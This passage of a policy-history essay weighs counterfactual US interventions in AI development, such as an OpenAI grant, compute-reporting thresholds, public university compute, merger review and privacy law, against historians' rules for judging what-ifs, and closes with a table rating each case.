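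Altman blames the pace of the technology. He told Axios that he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" after his testimony, but that people had trouble working out how to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. This is difficult, but the European Union and California faced the same technology and passed laws.

A lack of expertise explains the confusion of June 2026 better than it explains the missing law. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that less than 1% of people with PhDs in AI go into government. The federal centre that tests AI models has an operating budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year for the tasks Trump has given it. Congress could have passed a simple reporting law without many experts, since it could have used Biden's order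 as a model.

All of this rests on one comparison, and other things changed besides ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and prominent researchers called for a pause a week later. Officials therefore had new evidence of what models could do, and the public was also more interested in them. Congress had also been growing more interested since 2016, so some of the hearings and bills of 2023 would probably have come about even without ChatGPT.

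The events of 2026 suggest that officials act faster in response to a specific danger than out of general interest. Biden imposed a reporting duty eleven months after ChatGPT's release, while Trump's administration, despite its dislike of regulation, forced the withdrawal of two models about two months after Mythos appeared. But officials in 2026 also had several years of experience with chip controls and with the labs, so the danger may not have been the only reason they moved faster.

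## Whether earlier action would have changed what the labs did

No country made labs report large training runs before ChatGPT, so there is no record of what such a rule would have done. Judging its effect requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if a specified thing had been different. People often make such claims about AI policy but seldom specify the change they have in mind. "Washington should have acted in 2018" could mean an $18 million grant or a ban on large models, which would have had very different effects.

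### How to judge a what-if

*Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy 2015) sets out rules for historians and political scientists who use counterfactuals. The imagined change should be small and easy to picture. A failed attempt to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 qualifies because the plot nearly failed anyway. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is too large a change, because whatever had made it democratic would have changed a great deal else. The chain of events that follows the change should also be short. If a chain has four steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all four happen is 24%.

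Levy also warns that even if one event had gone differently, later events might have led to the same outcome. Some historians say that a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 caused the United States to escalate the Vietnam War, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, compared such attacks to streetcars because another would soon come along.

A usable claim about the labs therefore has to specify a small change, the policy tool that would have produced it, the lab decision it would have affected, and the steps linking the change to that decision.

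The requirement that the change be small is hard to meet in AI policy. In Levy's view, an option that leaders overlooked by accident can count as a small change, but one they rejected because its drawbacks seemed too great cannot. Senior officials in the Obama and Trump administrations opposed early rules on principle. In 2016 Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. In a 2019 speech that Thierer quotes, Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology officer, rejected "preemptive, overly-burdensome, and innovation-killing regulations". A federal limit on training in 2019 would have required someone else in Kratsios's job or a change in his views.

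Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, objects that even a far-fetched change can identify a cause. If a car hits a wall at 100 kilometres an hour, we can say that nobody would have been hurt at 40, however unlikely the driver was to slow down. This is a good objection, so plausibility and effect need separate ratings.

### A federal grant to OpenAI in 2017

The 5,000 graphics processors that OpenAI wanted in July 2017 would have cost up to $18 million in the first year. That was a little under half of the $38 million that Musk donated early on, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). DARPA could have afforded this, and could have paid on condition that OpenAI report its largest experiments and warn officials before releasing anything sensitive.

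OpenAI might well have accepted. In January 2018 Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that the lab should try its best to remain a nonprofit and should give the government "trusted, unbiased policy advice". Under those conditions, a DARPA programme manager would have heard about GPT-2 before the public did and perhaps had some say in its staged release.

The grant probably would not have kept OpenAI from turning to investors. In the same email, which OpenAI later published, Brockman reported a "very large appetite for investments" among the people he had spoken to. He also wrote that when OpenAI lost staff, it was almost always over pay. A grant that paid for processors could not have given researchers shares in a company.

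OpenAI also needed money less urgently than its talk of billions suggests. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that the lab had enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth". If an agency had set harsh conditions, OpenAI could have turned down the money and kept looking for other funding.

The government would have had to commit far more to replace Microsoft as OpenAI's main funder. Musk told Altman that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. Federal funding on the scale he had in mind could have changed who controlled OpenAI and what it published, but officials would have had to believe in 2017 or 2018 what few people outside the labs believed.

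The idea of public ownership returned in 2026, when OpenAI discussed giving the federal government a stake in the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Under the proposal, other labs would give up similar stakes, and American households might receive shares. This would spread the profits more widely, but it would not necessarily give officials any say in what the labs train.

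### A duty to report large training runs

President Biden's 2023 order made developers report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³, so the threshold was higher by a factor of

10²⁶ ÷ (3.14 × 10²³) ≈ 318

If Washington had adopted the same 10²⁶ threshold in 2020, OpenAI could have trained GPT-3 without reporting it, because the threshold was about 318 times the compute GPT-3 used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 318-fold increase takes about 4.2 years, so the reporting requirement would first have covered a model in about mid-2024. This roughly fits the estimate in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that two publicly available models had passed 10²⁶ by April 2025.

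A lower threshold would have worked better. The table's training figures for GPT-3 and three later models from Google and DeepMind come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

| Threshold (operations) | GPT-3 (2020) | Gopher (2021) and Chinchilla (2022) | PaLM (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 318 times too small | About 180 times too small | 40 times too small |
| 10²⁵ | 32 times too small | About 18 times too small | 4 times too small |
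| 10²⁴ | 3 times too small | Just under 2 times too small | Covered |
| 10²³ | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A threshold of 10²³ operations would have covered all four models. It would have left out GPT-2 and the second-largest version of GPT-3, which took about a quarter of the threshold amount. Officials would probably have received a few reports a year from a few rich organisations. DeepMind, which trained Gopher and Chinchilla, is in London, so the rule would also have had to cover foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

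After May 2020, anyone could have chosen a suitable compute threshold using the calculation that Brown and colleagues published in an appendix to the GPT-3 paper. To cover GPT-3 itself, officials would have had to set a threshold earlier, and they had enough information to do so. The largest training run in the OpenAI study that Brockman described to Congress in 2018 was for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations. A rule requiring developers to report any training run that broke this record would have covered GPT-3, which used about twice as much compute.

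A threshold based on a forecast might have missed GPT-3. If an official had assumed that compute would keep doubling every three and a half months, as in Brockman's testimony, the threshold two years later would have been about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 60 times what GPT-3 used. To set a threshold that covered GPT-3, the official needed to know the current record but did not need a good forecast.

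A reporting requirement in 2020 fails Levy's test, because the administration's guidance that year discouraged new rules. A requirement in 2021 is easier to imagine, because Ben Buchanan and his colleagues were in the White House by then and could have tried the law that Biden used two years later. But they would have had to persuade the busy superiors who spent more than a year on the chip controls.

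A reporting duty would not have stopped OpenAI from training anything, and officials would have learned about GPT-3 only a few months before the paper was published. The duty would have become more useful as labs grew more secretive. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not announce it until March 2023. Officials would have known about GPT-4 before ChatGPT was released.

ChatGPT could still have surprised officials. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples and human judgments. Heim and Koessler note that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute used in training, although improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Officials who read a report on the original model would have learned its size, but not that OpenAI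 was about to turn it into a free chatbot.

Requiring labs to test models with the government could have changed more. In July 2026 Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before a release, as Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* Altman did not describe the changes, so they may have concerned the model, its safeguards or the release plan. Officials also had far more bargaining power by then. Earlier that month the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models, according to Axios, and it had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two of Anthropic's models.

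In 2020 the government had no institute for testing models like GPT-3 and no specific danger to test for. Altman told Axios that working closely with government safety institutes would become more important as models became more capable. A test of GPT-3 would probably have found false statements, biased text and some help for propagandists. OpenAI already knew about these problems and released the model to selected customers anyway, with limits on its use. Government testing might have led to tighter limits or delayed the release by a few months.

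### Public computing for universities

Universities had only recently fallen behind when OpenAI was looking for money. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever told colleagues that a big cluster had previously let Google run more experiments but not larger ones, so an academic lab could compete. Engineers had since learned to make hundreds of processors work on one experiment, which Sutskever estimated had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. To keep up, a public computing cluster would have had to open soon afterwards and grow every year. The National AI Research Resource still had no computers in November 2022.

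France's support for BLOOM suggests what American researchers might have done with such a machine. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) describes how BLOOM's researchers planned to use their time on a public supercomputer. At a little over a third of peak speed, a million hours on Nvidia's A100 chip is about 4 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than GPT-3 took. The researchers tested ideas on models with 1.3 billion parameters before committing the rest of the hours. They followed GPT-2's architecture and took many settings from GPT-3. Their main design change was to leave out a method of saving compute on long texts, because it saved almost nothing at that size.

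Two years after GPT-3, researchers with public money and different values built a model very like it. They differed from OpenAI mainly in how they released it. A similar American project would have trained more independent experts and given outsiders a large model to study, but it's hard to see why it would have made OpenAI train a smaller one. It might even have sped the labs up, since they hire from universities and read academic papers.

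### Review of the Google and Microsoft deals

If regulators had stopped Google from buying DeepMind in 2014, the effects might have been large, because DeepMind depended on Google's computers. Sutskever wrote in 2017 that DeepMind had rented 5,000 processors from Google Brain, another Google AI group, for AlphaGo. Without Google, DeepMind would have had to find another rich owner or take on more modest projects.

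OpenAI might not have existed either. Quartz (2026) reports that Musk testified in 2026 that he helped found it after a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than AI, and Musk wanted "the opposite of Google", according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. But Google would still have had a large AI group without DeepMind, and Musk might have been just as alarmed.

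The assumptions in a counterfactual also have to be consistent with each other. Levy gives the example of the economist Robert Fogel, who asked how the American economy would have grown without railways and assumed that cars would have arrived sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a country able to build cars could have built railways. The same problem arises with DeepMind. A competition law strict enough to block the purchase of a small company with no product would also have blocked other buyers, including Facebook, which had reportedly been interested. It would also have changed the rest of the technology industry in the eight years before ChatGPT. With so many changes, nobody can say whether language models would have arrived earlier or later.

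Microsoft's 2019 investment is easier to assess. Microsoft did not buy OpenAI, so ordinary merger review was a poor fit. Even in 2025, after Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, Britain's competition regulator concluded that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. If American regulators had blocked the 2019 deal anyway, Altman would probably have found another investor. OpenAI had enough money for about two years, and it used Google for computing until he arranged the move to Microsoft. A milder condition, such as barring Microsoft from being the exclusive cloud provider, could have made OpenAI less dependent on one company without much affecting GPT-3.

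### A federal privacy or data law

Congress came closer to passing a general privacy law than any other measure that needed legislation. But the 2022 House bill would not have covered most of GPT-3's training data, even if it had become law several years earlier. The bill exempted publicly available information, and OpenAI trained the model mainly on web pages, books and Wikipedia.

Europe's data-protection law had no such general exemption, but when Italy enforced it against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI only had to give Europeans more control over their data to restore the service. An American version would probably have led to similar changes somewhat earlier, along with more filtering of names and addresses.

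A law requiring permission for every text used in training would have affected the labs more, though no such law was close to passing. DeepMind trained Gopher on about 325 billion tokens. Months later it trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.34 trillion tokens with almost the same compute, and got better results. Labs were discovering that they needed much more text, and a strict law would have made that text scarce. They would have had to buy licences, which would have been easier for companies such as Google, which had money and users of their own, than for a new lab.

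### Whether the early choices lasted

Those who think early action mattered most argue that early choices are hard to undo. Ramzanali and Lenhart extend their idea of regulatory debt to the markets around AI. They argue that Congress never properly regulated the data brokers, cloud companies, search engines and app stores that AI companies now depend on, so a law covering only a few frontier labs will leave most of the problem in place.

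In a 2025 essay for Foreign Affairs, Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who worked on AI in the Biden White House, warned that "the American way of developing AI is reaching its limits" and called for a grand bargain between the government and technology companies. Such a bargain would presumably have been easier to reach in 2017, when OpenAI had about 55 employees.

The opposing view is that competition, published research and cheaper compute would have produced similar models anyway. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever wrote that if researchers had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". He also wrote that with enough money OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He thought the technology was coming whatever OpenAI did, but that it mattered a great deal who built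 it first.

The evidence supports him on the models. Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, before GPT-3, and within two years of GPT-3 Google had trained PaLM with eight times as much compute. But Google's researchers had read the GPT-3 paper, so PaLM shows only that others could copy the method quickly. Without the paper, they might have taken a year or two longer to find the method themselves.

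The timing of releases was less inevitable. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT and chose not to offer it freely to the public. OpenAI's leaders had doubts about ChatGPT too. A small intervention in 2022 could plausibly have delayed ChatGPT's release by months, though the delay would probably have ended once another company released something similar.

Some supposedly fixed choices also turned out to be easy to reverse. OpenAI capped its investors' profits in 2019 and dropped the cap in 2025. It published GPT-3's compute in 2020 but withheld GPT-4's. A federal rule requiring OpenAI to keep the cap or continue publishing might have had more effect than the company's own promises did. Private ownership has been much harder to reverse, because investors who have put in billions expect a return.

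Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the government's early absence hardly matters because it will eventually take charge. In "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that a government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, whatever anyone wanted. He compares this to early 2020, when officials dismissed COVID and then, within weeks, shut down the country and spent more than a tenth of its annual income. He admits that such responses are late and clumsy. The physicist Leo Szilard believed that slow officials had delayed the atomic bomb by at least a year. These precedents give reason to expect Washington to act eventually, but also to want officials to have had some practice first.

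### How early action could have done harm

Congress could easily have chosen a bad definition of the models to regulate. In 2020 people usually described language models by their number of parameters, and GPT-3 had ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). A law covering every model with more than 100 billion parameters would have included Google's GShard, a translation model that uses only some of its parameters at a time and took about 1/45 as much processor time to train as GPT-3. The law would also have covered Gopher but not Chinchilla, which was better, so by 2022 labs could have avoided it just by following the best research.

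Compute is a better measure, though it also has critics. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10²⁶ threshold arbitrary and argues that small models can also set new records for capability. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude guide to risk, but they recommend it as a first filter because a lab can estimate it before training and a cloud provider can check it. They want regulators to update the threshold as needed, and to decide on safeguards only after examining the model itself. An agency could have updated a threshold it set by rule in 2020, but one that Congress had written into statute would probably still be in place.

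An outdated threshold can also burden smaller companies. In 2020 only a rich lab could reach 10²³ operations. A company could later do so in a month with about 300 A100 chips running at 40% of peak speed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls thresholds below the frontier the most cautious choice but warns of unnecessary burdens. Even high thresholds soon cover many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028.

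Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the strongest version of this complaint in 2023, when he accused the heads of rival labs of seeking rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta gave its own models away, so it had an interest in the argument. The complaint has more force against licensing than against reporting, because a company that can afford 300 advanced chips can file a report but may not be able to wait a year for a license.

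The most serious danger of early government interest was a state-led race. In a 2017 email, Brockman wrote about a future government project in reply to Musk's worry about China. Officials who shared that worry might have wanted to build AGI in secret before China did. OpenAI would then have had no reason to publish the scaling laws or GPT-3, and outsiders would have known even less. China might have started its own programme in response.

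Aschenbrenner would welcome a government project, because he doubts that start-ups can protect their models from spies or slow down when safety requires it. But he also expects the final stage to be "like fighting a war", which is roughly what people who kept quiet about AGI in Washington feared. A large secret grant in 2017 would have carried much more of this risk than a requirement to report training runs, although any report that impressed the Pentagon would have carried some.

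### Rating the cases

Confidence in the table refers to the likely effect, and is lower where the chain of events is longer or where nothing similar has happened elsewhere.

| Change | Plausibility at the time | Likely effect on the labs | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of about $18 million to OpenAI, 2017 | Moderate | Earlier warning to officials, but probably still private investors | Moderate |
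| Federal funding in the billions, 2017–18 | Very low | Different control of OpenAI and more secrecy | Low |
| Reporting duty at 10²³ operations | Low in 2020, moderate in 2021 | Almost none on training, but better-informed officials | Fairly high |
| Duty to test with the government, 2020 | Low | Short delays and some changes to safeguards | Low |
| Large public computers for universities, from 2018 | Moderate | More outside research, with little change in the labs' own plans | Fairly high |
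| Blocking Google's purchase of DeepMind, 2014 | Very low | Possibly very large, in an unknown direction | Very low |
| Blocking Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, 2019 | Low | Another investor and perhaps some delay | Moderate |
| Privacy law like the 2022 House bill, by 2020 | Moderate | Minor changes in how labs handled personal data | Moderate |
| Law requiring permission for all training text, by 2020 | Very low | Less data, higher costs and an advantage for large companies | Low |

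The more plausible changes would mainly have affected what officials and outside researchers knew, and their value depends on what those people would have done with the knowledge. Members of Congress did little with Brockman's figures in 2018, but reports sent every few months to an official whose job was to read them would have been harder to forget than one afternoon of testimony.
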